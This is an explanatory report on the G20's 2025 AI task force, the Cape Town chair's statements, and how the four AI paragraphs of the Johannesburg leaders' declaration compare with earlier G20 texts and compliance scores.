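# The G20 AI Task Force and the AI Text of the 2025 Johannesburg Leaders' Declaration

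## The task force, its documents and who agreed to them

The G20 Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development was a temporary body that South Africa set up and chaired in 2025, during its presidency of the Group of Twenty (G20). Ministers closed its work in Cape Town on 30 September 2025, and South Africa issued a statement of the results. On 22 November the G20's leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg. Four of its 122 paragraphs deal with AI. The statement and the declaration share whole sentences but differ in standing, and neither has the agreement of every G20 member.

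### How the G20 works

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. According to *G20 AND Artificial Intelligence*, a page kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research group, the members account for 85 per cent of the world's economic output and about two-thirds of its population. The group was formed in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, and its leaders have held summits since 2008. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat and cannot bind its members. In the Rio de Janeiro declaration, G20 leaders (2024) called it "a Leaders-led and informal group" and said it should remain so.

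The G20 has no secretariat. Instead, one member holds the presidency for a year, starting on 1 December. It sets the agenda, hosts the meetings and drafts the texts, with support from the previous and next holders. Finance ministers and central bank governors run one track of work. Sherpas, the leaders' personal envoys, run the other and oversee working groups of officials from the relevant ministries. The officials negotiate a draft over several meetings, and their ministers adopt it if they can agree. The sherpas then negotiate the summit declaration, drawing on what the ministers have produced. Outside organisations such as UN agencies and think tanks, known as knowledge partners, supply many of the studies and some of the first drafts.

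### How the task force arose

Before 2025 the G20 dealt with AI mainly in its Digital Economy Working Group, the standing group of digital officials and ministers. The group's best-known product is the G20 AI Principles, which digital ministers agreed on in 2019 under Japan's presidency. The principles are based on those that the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, had adopted a month earlier. Under the G20 principles, which are not binding, those who build and use AI should be fair and accountable, make decisions transparently, and respect the rule of law, privacy, equality and labour rights.

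The idea of a separate body came from the Rio summit. In paragraph 79 of their declaration, the leaders looked forward to discussions in a "High-Level Initiative/Task-Force on Artificial Intelligence and Innovation" under South Africa's presidency. The slash suggests that members had not settled what kind of body they wanted, and they gave it no task beyond supporting the AI efforts listed in the preceding paragraphs. South Africa chose a task force and added data governance and sustainable development to the title.

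Timcke's *G20 Task Force 3* reproduces South Africa's concept note, which focuses on barriers: unequal access to digital infrastructure, a concentrated AI market, too few skilled people, and weak rules for data. South Africa wanted to treat AI and data governance together, across the G20's sherpa and finance tracks. It promised to launch an AI for Africa initiative and a facility to help governments with technology policy, hold two high-level workshops, and produce a high-level statement that "will commit the G20" to developing and spreading ethical and sustainable AI. AI was still a secondary matter for the presidency, whose four headline priorities were disaster resilience, debt, finance for energy transitions, and critical minerals.

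The task force first met online on 25 and 26 February 2025, chaired by Alfred Mashishi of South Africa's communications department. CAIDP reports that all G20 members welcomed it, and by then the number of workshops had risen from two to three. The second meeting took place in Gqeberha alongside the Digital Economy Working Group and dealt with the terms of reference. At the third, in Limpopo, Deputy Communications Minister Gungubele described a larger role for the task force as the "nerve centre" for following how every G20 working group, from tourism to health, handled AI (*3rd meeting of G20 task force on AI, data, governance and innovation*). It would coordinate and advise the other groups without taking over their work. Gungubele still expected the year to end in a ministerial declaration.

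The task force's work overlapped with that of the Digital Economy Working Group. The same South African department ran both, and AI was one of the working group's four priorities. The working group's ministers met in Cape Town on 29 September, and the task force's ministers met there on 30 September. South Africa attached the digital ministers' text as Annex 1 to the G20's *Chair’s Statement* (2025) from the task force and presented the task force's themes as additions to it. The task force's statement and the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair’s Statement* (2025) share one long sentence, word for word, on "risk-based and human-centric" AI policy. Readers need both statements to see what the Cape Town meetings produced on AI.

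### Kinds of document, and what happened in Cape Town

By tradition, G20 leaders issue a declaration only when all members agree, and ministers do the same with a ministerial declaration or statement. Both are political promises without legal force. When members cannot agree, the presidency can issue a chair's statement, or chair's summary, on its own authority. Such a text describes what members did and did not agree on, according to ISS Today's *On paper, it was Africa's G20*, an analysis from the Institute for Security Studies, an African research institute. An annex carries even less weight. It is often written by a knowledge partner, and a meeting that "notes" an annex has not adopted its contents.

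The wording of a G20 document usually shows whether it is a joint statement or a chair's statement. The trade ministers' joint statement of 10 October opens with "We, the G20 Ministers responsible for Trade and Investment" (G20, 2025). In the task force's text, most sentences say that "the meeting" noted, recognised or welcomed something. Finance ministers have often had to settle for a chair's statement since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a South African official told TimesLIVE (2025).

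South Africa issued the digital ministers' text as a chair's statement rather than a ministerial declaration because the United States rejected it. Research ICT Africa's *Building camels, not horses* (2025) gives an insider's account of the negotiations. The think tank had helped with the draft as a knowledge partner and regretted the outcome. Delegates to the working group went through the draft declaration paragraph by paragraph from 22 to 25 September. The United States did not attend in person, but in a virtual statement at the start it disagreed with substantial parts of the text, said it saw little value in line-by-line negotiation, and recommended a chair's statement. The delegates present continued and agreed on a text, which the US representative rejected at the ministers' meeting on 29 September.

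Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* contrasts this result with "a binding commitment for the G20 as a whole". That overstates the loss, since a ministerial declaration would not have been legally binding. Although the chair's statement is formally the host's text, its contents are a compromise. During the four days, other members had already weakened the draft's language on human rights and marginalised communities, and the presidency had no opportunity to restore it afterwards.

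It is less certain that the task force's own text failed for the same reason. South Africa had planned a joint declaration but had given that up by 30 September. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, was already offering its support for "the Chair's Statement" in its remarks at the meeting. The Digital Agency's *Result of the G20 Digital Economy Ministerial Meeting in South Africa*, a Japanese government report, records a chair's statement for each of the two days and gives no reason for either. The closest explanation is in Research ICT Africa's *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* (2025), published the day after. It blames unnamed "key G20 Member States" for a "collapsed compromise", but it is mostly about the working group.

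Among the sentences about what "the meeting" noted, a few also begin with "we will promote" or "we encourage", which appears to be wording left over from a joint declaration. The most likely explanation is that the US refusal of 29 September determined the form of both texts, but this is an inference, because Research ICT Africa ties the US veto only to the digital ministers' declaration.

### The dispute over adoption in Johannesburg

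President Donald Trump kept all US officials away from the leaders' summit over widely discredited allegations that South Africa persecutes its white minority. It was the first US boycott of a G20 summit (Bartlett, 2025, *G20 summit closes in South Africa after U.S. absence*). A week before the summit opened, the US embassy told South Africa in a diplomatic note that the United States "cannot support consensus on any documents negotiated under your Presidency" (AFP, 2025, *South Africa rejects US opposition to G20 summit declaration*). Washington would accept only a chair's statement that reflected the absence of consensus.

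The sherpas negotiated anyway, from Sunday 16 November until 8.30 a.m. on Friday 21 November, working through the last night, according to the Daily Maverick (2025). Argentina took part and opposed references to gender and to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. South African officials said it left the talks just before the sherpas were to adopt the draft.

Leaders usually adopt the declaration at the end of a summit, but on Saturday they adopted it at the start. ISS Today calls the move deft, "some might say crafty", because it pre-empted an Argentine refusal, which came only after the text had been adopted without objection. Reuters' *G20 summit in South Africa adopts declaration despite US boycott, opposition* (2025) gives a slightly different order of events, in which the Argentine foreign minister, Pablo Quirno, told the summit that his country "cannot endorse the declaration", and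 President Cyril Ramaphosa noted this and went ahead. Quirno's stated objection was to the sentence on the Middle East, not to the AI text.

The 2024 declaration began "We, the Leaders of the G20, met in Rio de Janeiro". The leaders' declaration of the G20 (2025) begins "We, Leaders of the G20, who gathered in Johannesburg", which can be read as covering only those who came. Ramburuth, Muthayan and colleagues (2026) write in *South Africa’s G20 Presidency in a Fragmented World* that the drafters chose the wording for this purpose. Their report was published by the Institute for Economic Justice, a South African think tank that sat in on the negotiations as a partner of the sherpa team. The G20 innovation ministers who met under the US presidency of 2026 used a similar formula, signing as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill".

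The American case that the declaration lacked consensus rests on past practice. A senior official told Reuters that the G20 by long tradition issues "only consensus deliverables", and it is hard to call a text that the largest member has rejected in writing a consensus document. Every summit from 2008 on had indeed ended in a consensus declaration, as the Daily Maverick (2025) pointed out the weekend before.

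South Africa answered that a member who stays away gives up its say in the decision. Its foreign ministry spokesman called the US demand "coercion by absentia" and a recipe for paralysis. The foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, argued in a broadcast interview quoted by the Cyprus Mail that an invited guest's absence cannot stop a multilateral forum from deciding. That is a reasonable answer to Washington, which had refused to join the preparatory talks, but it does not apply to Argentina, which had negotiated for most of the week and had its foreign minister in the hall. South Africa needed a looser standard for Argentina, and Ramaphosa's spokesman offered one when he said there was "what we call sufficient consensus."

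The G20 has no charter that defines consensus, so nobody can rule on whether the Johannesburg declaration had it. If consensus means that no member objects, the declaration did not have it. Either side can cite the leaders' closing paragraph, which commits the group both to consensus and to having all members take part in its summits. Reuters' *G20 declaration in defiance of US marks rare victory for multilateralism* (2025) counts all but two members as backing the text. That is 19 of 21, much more support than a chair's statement has but less than the Rio declaration had.

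### Three questions for reading the texts

Readers can judge how much weight to give any passage in these documents by checking who agreed to it, which main verb it uses, and whether it names an actor, a sum of money and a date.

The type of document mostly shows who agreed to it, but the wording of individual sentences can also indicate dissent. The G20 leaders wrote in Johannesburg that "most members" recognise the importance of climate-related financial risks, and that "members who are signatories" want a treaty on the high seas put into effect quickly. The four AI paragraphs contain no such qualifier, so the 19 members endorsed all of them.

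The verbs in a declaration have a rough order of strength. "Commit" is a promise by the signatories, "welcome" expresses approval of an action, "note" records that something exists, and "encourage" leaves the action to whoever chooses to take it. This order is diplomatic custom rather than a G20 rule, and practitioners apply it loosely. Ramburuth and colleagues, for instance, count 55 uses of "commit" or "commitment" in the Johannesburg text and 60 in the shorter Rio text, along with 27 uses of "voluntary" in Johannesburg and 8 in Rio. They read the change as a slight softening.

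The leaders' declarations use different verbs for different degrees of support. In 2019 the leaders committed to a "human-centered approach to AI" but, in the same sentence, only welcomed the G20 AI Principles. In Johannesburg they committed to implementing a set of approaches on food security and to reviewing progress, but only noted the UN's negotiations on a tax convention.

The declaration specifies actors, sums and dates in places. For example, it sets a target of cutting the rate of young people without work, education or training by a further 5 per cent from its 2024 level by 2030. Failure to meet such a specific target can be seen, which is seldom true of vaguer promises. The G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that checks whether members keep their G20 commitments, gave members an average score of 100 per cent on a 2023 AI commitment, but a perfect score is easier to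 reach when a commitment is less specific.

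## What the task force delivered in Cape Town

The Cape Town statement has five pages of text and a two-page annex on data governance. It begins with general positions on AI policy, followed by a series of themes and the studies and services that outside organisations had prepared during the year. As a chair's statement, it gives South Africa's account of what the participants supported.

### The right to regulate

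After a few lines on the benefits and risks of AI, the meeting's text affirms the right of jurisdictions to "develop, adopt and regulate AI", as long as they respect international law and the legal frameworks that apply to them. The same sentence acknowledges a need for global cooperation but leaves decisions about rules to each government, or to the European Union, which the word "jurisdictions" also covers. It does not require anyone to regulate, so governments with strict AI laws and those with none can both accept it.

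The meeting then reaffirmed its existing commitment to AI governance that is "risk-based and human-centric, development-oriented, innovation-friendly". Risk-based rules are stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm, and human-centric rules put people's rights and interests first. The other two adjectives favour growth and lighter regulation. The G20 text does not rank the four, so most current AI policies would fit the description.

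The meeting welcomed two UN General Assembly resolutions, one on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development and the other on helping countries build AI capacity. It recalled the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. It wanted developing countries to take a meaningful part in governing AI, but did not choose an institution to govern it. The meeting "acknowledged" the 2019 G20 AI Principles among several initiatives, while the digital ministers had used the stronger verb "reaffirmed" in their statement the previous day.

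### The themes

Data governance, meaning the rules and practices for collecting, sharing and using data, comes first. The meeting called it "an imperative" for responsible AI and noted a workshop and two documents on the subject, but made no requests. Those are in the annex, which summarises the workshop. Participants encouraged technology companies to contribute to national AI programmes, "including where they extract data value", meaning that a company that profits from a country's data should give something back. The annex does not specify how much or in what form. Participants also discussed using public-private partnerships to pay for shared pools of local-language data.

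The annex also refers to "data free flow with trust", the idea that data should cross borders freely as long as it stays protected. That is hard to combine with the request to companies. A government that lets data leave freely can't restrict foreign companies' access to it, which is one of its few ways to make them contribute. The annex lists both aims without discussing the conflict.

The meeting "supported" public-sector adoption of safe and trustworthy AI to improve services and make government more efficient, while respecting human rights and promoting transparency, fairness and accountability. "Supported" is more favourable than "noted", but the passage specifies no particular service or date. Its one practical point is that civil servants need digital skills as well as knowledge of their own field.

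The meeting "encouraged" closer international cooperation on scientific research without naming who should cooperate with whom. It said this cooperation should build computing infrastructure, accessible datasets, training, joint scientific programmes, and "partnership and funding mechanisms". That last phrase is the closest the main text comes to mentioning money outside the passage on Africa, and it is not tied to any fund or contributor. The meeting also said open-source software and shared datasets "can be helpful" to local AI industries if their owners provide them on "voluntary and mutually agreed terms", which excludes compulsory technology transfers.

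The passage on information integrity deals mainly with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. It is nearly identical to a paragraph in the digital ministers' statement. Workshop participants considered better ways to detect false content and reflected on how AI applications and social media platforms could watermark and label it, but the text contains no request that companies do so. In the digital ministers' version, "the G20 members" took part in the workshop, while in the task force's version only "some G20 members" did.

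The section on languages has the firmest wording. High-quality datasets in indigenous and local languages "are essential", and the intellectual property and cultural heritage of Indigenous Peoples and local communities "should be respected across the AI lifecycle". Access to the data should also respect a long list of interests, ending with "fair remuneration". That supports the principle that people whose language material trains a model deserve payment, but it does not specify who would pay, how to set the price, or whether the money should go to individual speakers, their communities or the copyright holders. The same list includes "the need for innovation", which a company could cite as a reason to pay less.

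The longest theme is the AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union. The statement then ends with a general appeal to members, guest countries and international organisations to contribute to the debate on governing AI and data. It does not provide for a successor to the task force or for a review. In Limpopo, Gungubele had promised "durable frameworks, not just declarations" and said that an immediate job for the task force was to map where AI matters most across the G20's sectors and identify where policy should intervene. The statement contains no such map, and the only other G20 working group it mentions is the Digital Economy Working Group.

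### The documents and the assistance facility

Outside organisations prepared six AI products named in the two Cape Town statements, not counting the AI for Africa Initiative. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, was responsible for four of them.

| Product | Prepared by | Purpose | Statement and verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Data Governance Priorities for Equitable and Sustainable AI* | African Union, UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, Research ICT Africa | Help countries frame their approach to governing data and AI | Task force: "noted" |
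| Toolkit on data governance | UNESCO | Explain how data systems relate to G20 themes | Task force: "noted" |
| *Digital Transformation: Capacity Building in the Public Sector* | UNESCO | Build digital skills in government | Task force: "noted" |
| Technology Policy Assistance Facility (TPAF) | UNESCO | Support governments in shaping AI policy | Task force: "welcomed" |
| *Toolkit to Reduce Inequalities Connected to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* | UNESCO, for the presidency | Inform national AI policy from design to deployment | Working group: "noted" |
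| Guidelines for access to data | Research ICT Africa and two University of Pretoria groups | Open public and private data to researchers and small firms | Working group: "noted and thanked" |

The statement's main text refers to the paper on data governance priorities as an annex, but the published annex only summarises the workshop and describes the paper's aim in one sentence. Readers of the statement therefore learn the themes of the discussion but little about which priorities the three organisations recommended.

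The data governance toolkit that the task force noted is probably a localised version of a global toolkit that UNESCO, the UN Development Programme, the International Telecommunication Union and the African Union launched in Geneva on 8 July 2025. CADE's *New data governance toolkit launched to support inclusive and ethical digital transformation* (2025) mentions plans for such a version to support South Africa's presidency. According to the annex, the toolkit that the task force noted also covers newer problems such as synthetic data (computer-generated data) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and it stresses the role of data protection authorities.

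The global toolkit, *Data Governance Toolkit* (Verhulst, 2025), is a workbook that takes officials through four questions: why they want to govern data, which principles should guide them, who is responsible, and what practices they need at each stage from planning and collection to use. Each part has a checklist, and a self-assessment helps an organisation find its weak points. For example, a health ministry could use the toolkit to decide who may approve the sharing of patient records and under what conditions. Verhulst warns that the general advice needs adapting to local conditions and does not replace legal advice. A working group of the UN-backed Broadband Commission produced the toolkit, which carries a disclaimer that it does not commit the commission or any of its members.

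TPAF is the only service among the six products. UNESCO runs it, and the meeting welcomed it as something that "can support G20 members and beyond" in making AI policies that respect human rights and serve the public interest. In Limpopo, Gungubele had described it as a way to share knowledge and support governments, particularly in the global South, as AI policy, ethics and regulation change quickly. The news site iAfrica likewise presented it as help with fast-moving problems of technology governance. These descriptions omit practical details such as how to apply, how many staff the facility has and who pays for it. The Cape Town statement is evidence only that UNESCO established TPAF, and it is unclear whether the facility has helped any country since its launch.

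### The working group's AI text

The inequality toolkit and the data access guidelines belong to the Digital Economy Working Group. The toolkit follows up a 2024 declaration, adopted by digital ministers in Maceió, Brazil, that emphasised equitable AI and reducing inequality. UNESCO prepared the toolkit for the presidency, which also held an online workshop on AI and inequality on 4 and 5 June.

Researchers and small firms often cannot get the data they need to build or study AI because governments and large companies hold it. To address this, Research ICT Africa's *Guidelines for access to data for researchers* suggest actions policymakers can take on law and regulation, institutional readiness, data sharing by public bodies and companies, technical standards, and data literacy. A companion pilot in South Africa is meant to improve access to datasets in African languages.

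The G20 working group's statement makes clearer requests on data than the task force's, and it specifies who should act on each one. It encourages G20 members and guest countries to adopt governance frameworks that make data available for AI, and suggests that governments set up data pools for small firms and AI start-ups. It also encourages companies to release data that could help in disasters or serve other public goals. All of these requests are voluntary.

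The working group also went further than the task force on checking AI systems. Its ministers "committed to address algorithmic bias" and to promote transparency and human oversight, partly by fostering evaluation frameworks and auditing tools that "assess real-world performance of AI systems, throughout their lifecycle". This matters because a system that does well in a developer's tests may do badly once a hospital or welfare office uses it, and its performance can change after release. The task force's own text has nothing on evaluation or auditing, although it attaches the working group's statement as an annex. The working group promised only to encourage experts and other interested parties to develop the tools by consensus. It did not require companies to submit to audits or governments to carry them out.

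### Two assessments

Research ICT Africa and the South Centre reached different conclusions about the Cape Town results. Research ICT Africa called the outcome a "collapsed compromise". It had worked on both tracks as a knowledge partner and helped write some of the documents, so it was disappointed partly because others had cut its text.

Research ICT Africa submitted invited statements on AI and data governance and on the digital economy in October 2025. In its general response to the G20 texts, the think tank said South Africa's presidency had tried to widen the G20's earlier focus on privacy and security to the whole chain of AI production, including exploited labour in mining, data labelling and content moderation, the energy and water that data centres use, and the effect of deepfakes on democracy. It called the failure to agree "gravely concerning" because "a handful of corporations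 in only two countries" were driving AI development with little regulation.

The two chair's statements support much of this complaint. Neither mentions mining, data labellers or content moderators, and the only sentence on the environmental concern is in the working group's text, which encourages efforts to reduce AI's impact on the environment. Both statements do have a passage on deepfakes. Research ICT Africa also regretted the loss of language on greater representation for the global South, and blamed a "pragmatic conservatism" among negotiators, who preferred to reuse wording from earlier presidencies. That account concerns the working group's draft, so it is weaker evidence about the task force's statement, which still calls for developing countries to take part in AI governance and mentions human rights five times.

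The South Centre judged the task force's text by whether it served developing countries, and supported it. The text included priorities that developing members of the G20 had championed, and it echoed a statement on AI governance by the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The South Centre particularly valued the right to regulate as a means for countries to secure fairness, transparency and accountability. It also commended the emphasis on data governance and welcomed TPAF and the AI for Africa Initiative. It believes the UN should keep a central role in governing AI, and wanted the text to go further on this point.

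Some of what the South Centre praised is not in the published statement. Its remarks supported a recognition that AI systems must address "biases and digital and data inequalities" that lead to discrimination, but the task force's text mentions neither bias nor discrimination. The remarks also refer to the "equal participation" of all nations, while the published text uses "meaningful participation". The South Centre may have paraphrased loosely, or it may have prepared its remarks from an earlier and stronger draft. The web summary of the remarks, South Centre's *G20 Task Force* (2025), uses "meaningful participation", but it also links the right to regulate with "fair remuneration for data contributions", which the Cape Town statement does not.

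## The AI paragraphs of the leaders' declaration compared with earlier G20 texts

The leaders' declaration carried over little of the Cape Town statement. The declaration's AI section uses the task force's full subject as its title and has four paragraphs, the last about Africa. Much of the wording in the other three comes from the Rio declaration of 2024, which in turn drew on the New Delhi declaration of 2023.

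### Paragraphs 44 to 46

In paragraph 44, G20 leaders "reiterate the potential" of AI and other digital technologies to do good and reduce inequalities. In Rio, they wrote that they "commit to harness" digital technologies against inequality. *The 2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Commitments* (Warren, 2024) counts this among the summit's 174 commitments.

The leaders then welcome the task force's work and commend South Africa for advancing global discussions on AI. Welcoming a body's work is weaker than endorsing its results, and the leaders did not mention the Cape Town statement, so they did not adopt its positions. A week before the summit, Kirton (2025), who directs the G20 Research Group, wrote in *Prospects for the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit* that he expected the leaders to endorse the results of both the task force and the Digital Economy Working Group, as well as two AI schemes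 of the International Telecommunication Union. The AI and digital paragraphs mention neither the working group nor the two schemes.

Most of the substance is in paragraph 45, where the leaders reaffirm the G20 AI Principles, which the task force had only "acknowledged". They also recall the New Delhi and Rio declarations, but only "on our commitments to harness the potential" of digital technologies, including AI. A government would therefore struggle to argue that everything those two declarations said about AI still applies.

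The next sentence is the only one in these three paragraphs in which the leaders commit to doing something. They "will work to promote international cooperation and further discussions" to unlock AI's potential, share its benefits fairly and mitigate its risks. They add that both developed and developing countries need a voice. They don't specify where or when the discussions should take place, or what they should produce.

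The leaders then list matters that "must be addressed" to ensure safe, secure and trustworthy AI: human rights, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight, ethics, biases, privacy, data protection and data governance. They do not assign this work to governments, companies or anyone else, and they do not define the terms here. "Appropriate human oversight" could mean that an official approves every decision an AI system makes about welfare payments, or that somebody reviews the system once a year.

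Paragraph 45 ends by recognising the role of the United Nations in promoting cooperation on AI, "alongside other relevant existing fora", but does not put the UN in charge.

In paragraph 46 the leaders "note" the establishment of TPAF, which the Cape Town meeting had "welcomed". The weaker verb was probably deliberate, since the leaders used "welcome" for the task force in paragraph 44 and for the AI for Africa Initiative in paragraph 47, though diplomats do not always choose these verbs carefully. The wording has no direct effect on the facility, which UNESCO runs.

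### AI in the finance and digital paragraphs

AI also appears in paragraph 68, on financial stability. The leaders support "harnessing the opportunities of AI, crypto assets and related fintech developments" in finance and mitigating the risks. They encourage countries to implement a global regulatory framework for crypto assets from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, and other standard-setting bodies. They also welcome the board's review of how countries are carrying out its crypto recommendations, but they cite no comparable framework or review for AI.

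Paragraphs 108 and 109 cover general digital policy and do not mention AI. In paragraph 108 the leaders reaffirm earlier commitments to universal internet access and to "halving the gender digital divide by 2030", meaning the gap between women's and men's access to digital technology. The halving commitment is the only target with a number and a date in the paragraphs discussed here, and it was already in the Rio text. Paragraph 109 is a single sentence recognising the potential of digital public infrastructure, the shared systems on which governments and companies build digital services. In New Delhi the leaders had welcomed a voluntary framework for such systems and India's plan for a global repository of them.

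### What became of the Cape Town themes

The AI and digital paragraphs omit the task force's affirmation that jurisdictions may "develop, adopt and regulate AI" and its "risk-based and human-centric" approach. The leaders also left out AI in public services, deepfakes, fair payment for language data, and the digital ministers' promise to foster auditing tools. Only paragraph 47, where the leaders want "representative datasets" for Africa, might reflect the task force's work on languages.

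Data governance received the least coverage relative to its prominence. It is in the section's title, but the body mentions it only in the task force's name and as the last item in the list of matters to address. Any press account that credits the leaders with an agreement on data portability, the ability to move one's data from one service to another, is therefore doubtful, since the AI and digital paragraphs contain no such agreement. iAfrica also overstated the outcome when it reported that leaders had "backed" TPAF and endorsed a 100-million-dollar fund for African start-ups. The leaders only noted TPAF, and the fund, a project of the G20's business forum, does not appear in the AI section.

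### What the leaders kept, dropped and added

The table compares the passages on AI in the last three declarations.

| Change in 2025 | Subject | New Delhi 2023 | Rio 2024 | Johannesburg 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | G20 AI Principles | Reaffirmed | Reaffirmed | Reaffirmed |
| Kept | List of matters to address, including human oversight | For "responsible" AI; no data governance | For "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI | Same as Rio, word for word |
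| Kept | Role of the UN | Absent | Alongside "other existing fora" | Alongside "other relevant existing fora" |
| Dropped | Discussions on "international governance for AI" | Promised | Promised | Absent |
| Dropped | Pro-innovation approach to regulation | Promised | Promised, more cautiously | Absent |
| Dropped | Generative AI | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |
| Dropped | UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Absent | Reaffirmed | Absent |
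| Dropped | AI and workers | Absent | One paragraph | Absent |
| Added | TPAF | Absent | Absent | Noted |
| Added | AI for Africa Initiative | Absent | Absent | Welcomed |

Earlier summits dealt with AI more briefly. The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) recounts that leaders adopted a human-centred approach to AI in Osaka in 2019, promised further discussions of that approach in Riyadh in 2020, and promised in Rome in 2021 to act on the G20 AI Principles in a way that took account of small firms. In Bali in 2022, they committed to a human-centric digital transformation, according to the *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025).

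The commitment to human oversight predates South Africa's presidency. G20 leaders had included it in New Delhi, in an almost identical list. The Rio drafters added data governance and replaced "responsible" with "safe, secure, and trustworthy", a phrase that also appears in the title of a March 2024 UN General Assembly resolution.

The passages that the Johannesburg leaders dropped were more specific. In Rio, G20 leaders had devoted a paragraph mainly to AI at work. They acknowledged risks to workers' rights and well-being, encouraged companies to consult staff when introducing digital tools, and welcomed labour ministers' decision to write guidelines for using AI in the workplace. The Johannesburg leaders did not follow up on those guidelines in their AI section, and their paragraph on decent work does not mention AI. Warren found five commitments in Rio's AI section. The Johannesburg leaders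 repeated only the one on international cooperation as a commitment, in shorter form.

None of the paragraphs on AI mentions frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), the possibility that AI could cause severe harm on a large scale, or safety testing before release. "Safety" is one word in the list, and the leaders promise to "mitigate risks" without identifying any. The same was true of the New Delhi and Rio declarations, so South Africa did not drop any such language from them.

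### The missing words "international governance"

The most important deletion is the promise to discuss international AI governance. In both New Delhi and Rio, the leaders promised to promote international cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI". In Johannesburg, they promised "further discussions to unlock the full potential of AI". The rest of the sentence is mostly unchanged, including the part about the voices of developed and developing countries.

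This changes what a government has to do to keep the promise. If a G20 member paid for AI training in another country but refused to attend any talks on common rules, it would have kept half of its promise under the New Delhi wording, but could reasonably claim to have kept all of it under the Johannesburg wording.

The deletion also matters for later negotiations because officials like to reuse language that members have already accepted. A delegate who wants to restore the phrase must now cite the 2024 Rio text and explain why the leaders left it out in 2025.

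The practical loss may be small, however. The leaders still recognised the UN's role in AI cooperation and listed regulation among the matters to address. The earlier promise was only to hold discussions, and governments can continue those at the UN and elsewhere without the G20's encouragement.

There is little evidence that governments opposed to international regulation caused the change, although the United States had rejected the whole process and Argentina negotiated until the last night. Ramburuth and colleagues give no reason for the change. They trace difficulties with the two countries to language on finance, trade, intellectual property, gender, climate and fossil fuels, but do not list AI. The leaders also dropped the "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, which opponents of strict rules would have had less reason to remove.

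The AI wording of the second draft, which dates from after 16 October, would indicate whether the negotiators cut the phrase in the last five weeks or earlier. They added a great deal of text in those weeks. According to *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit* (Kirton 2025), the second draft had 7,770 words and the final text 10,940.

Ramburuth and colleagues do not discuss the deletion in their section on AI. They credit the declaration with supporting the inclusion of developing countries in "global governance efforts", which better describes the Rio text. Overall, they still call the AI section "institutionally cautious and operationally weak". As partners of the South African team, they had little incentive to belittle the result, so their criticism deserves some weight.

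They are right that the leaders dropped the passage on workers. They also regret the loss of Rio's language on the digital divide, but much of it moved to paragraph 108, without its link to AI. They object that the phrase "alongside other relevant existing fora" weakens the UN's role, but Rio had the same phrase without the word "relevant". Their more basic objection, that the UN has no AI rules it can enforce, would apply to either wording.

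### Counting words and commitments

The word counts by Ramburuth and colleagues suggest that the Johannesburg text is slightly softer than Rio's, but their figures for New Delhi, with 30 uses of "voluntary" and only 29 of "commit", complicate the comparison. Because the three texts differ in length, rates are a fairer measure. By Kirton's word totals, "commit" appears about 5 times per thousand words in Johannesburg, 6.6 times in Rio and twice in New Delhi. "Voluntary" appears about 2.5, 0.9 and 2.1 times respectively. Johannesburg is softer than Rio on both measures, but Rio's drafters used "voluntary" unusually rarely.

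These counts cover whole declarations, so readers can learn almost nothing about AI from them. The word "commit" does not occur in Rio's three AI paragraphs. It occurs once in Johannesburg's four, when the leaders recall their earlier commitments. "Voluntary" occurs twice in the Johannesburg paragraphs, both times in the one on Africa.

The G20 Research Group counted 195 commitments in the Johannesburg declaration, 21 more than in Rio. Ten of the 195 concern the digital economy. Kirton describes the commitments as precise and politically binding, but classes 70 per cent of all 195 as weak because the leaders mostly promised to continue what they were already doing. Professor Danny Bradlow, whom Ramburuth and colleagues quote, considers the declaration "almost totally devoid of commitments for which states can be held accountable". The assessments differ partly because the research group counts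 a statement of intent as a commitment even if it has no deadline or measurable result, and Bradlow does not.

The group also graded the declaration's wording against goals its analysts had set for each subject before the summit. *2025 G20 Johannesburg Summit Goals Set and Met* (Kaur and Wu 2025) gives the digital economy a B overall, with an A+ for the language on connectivity. The AI goal, a commitment to foster governance frameworks that ensure transparency, accountability and fairness, received a C+. The only relevant text the analysts found was the list of matters to address, which the drafters had copied from the Rio declaration.

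### What the compliance scores measure

The G20 Research Group scores compliance by selecting some commitments from each summit and looking for public evidence of what every member did about them before the next summit. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The group converts the average into a percentage, so an average of 0 becomes 50 per cent.

For New Delhi, it selected the promise on AI cooperation and "international governance". A member received +1 if it took part in both international cooperation and discussions on governance, and 0 if it cooperated without discussing governance. Raina and Batra report that all 20 members at the time scored +1.

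The entry for Argentina shows how little this required. The evidence includes a seminar on AI and web accessibility that Argentina organised with a body of the Organization of American States, and a regional conference on AI and digital sovereignty. It also includes the UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024, which was adopted by consensus, so every G20 country could claim the same credit. The analysts accepted support for existing efforts as well as new ones, and even a verbal affirmation could count as promoting cooperation.

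The perfect score is therefore good evidence that G20 members kept talking about AI governance in 2023 and 2024. It does not show that the New Delhi declaration caused them to do so, since many of these meetings would have taken place anyway. It also does not measure whether the talks produced rules or made any AI system safer.

The Rio leaders repeated the governance promise, but none of the 13 commitments that the G20 Research Group scored from that summit was about AI. The closest was a promise to work with digital platforms on transparency and responsibility, for which Wu and Kaur report an average compliance score of +0.57, or 79 per cent. The group reports that members averaged 70 per cent across all 13. Kirton puts the United States at only 27 per cent and expects weak delivery on the Johannesburg commitments too, partly because very few of them require anyone to monitor or report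 on progress.

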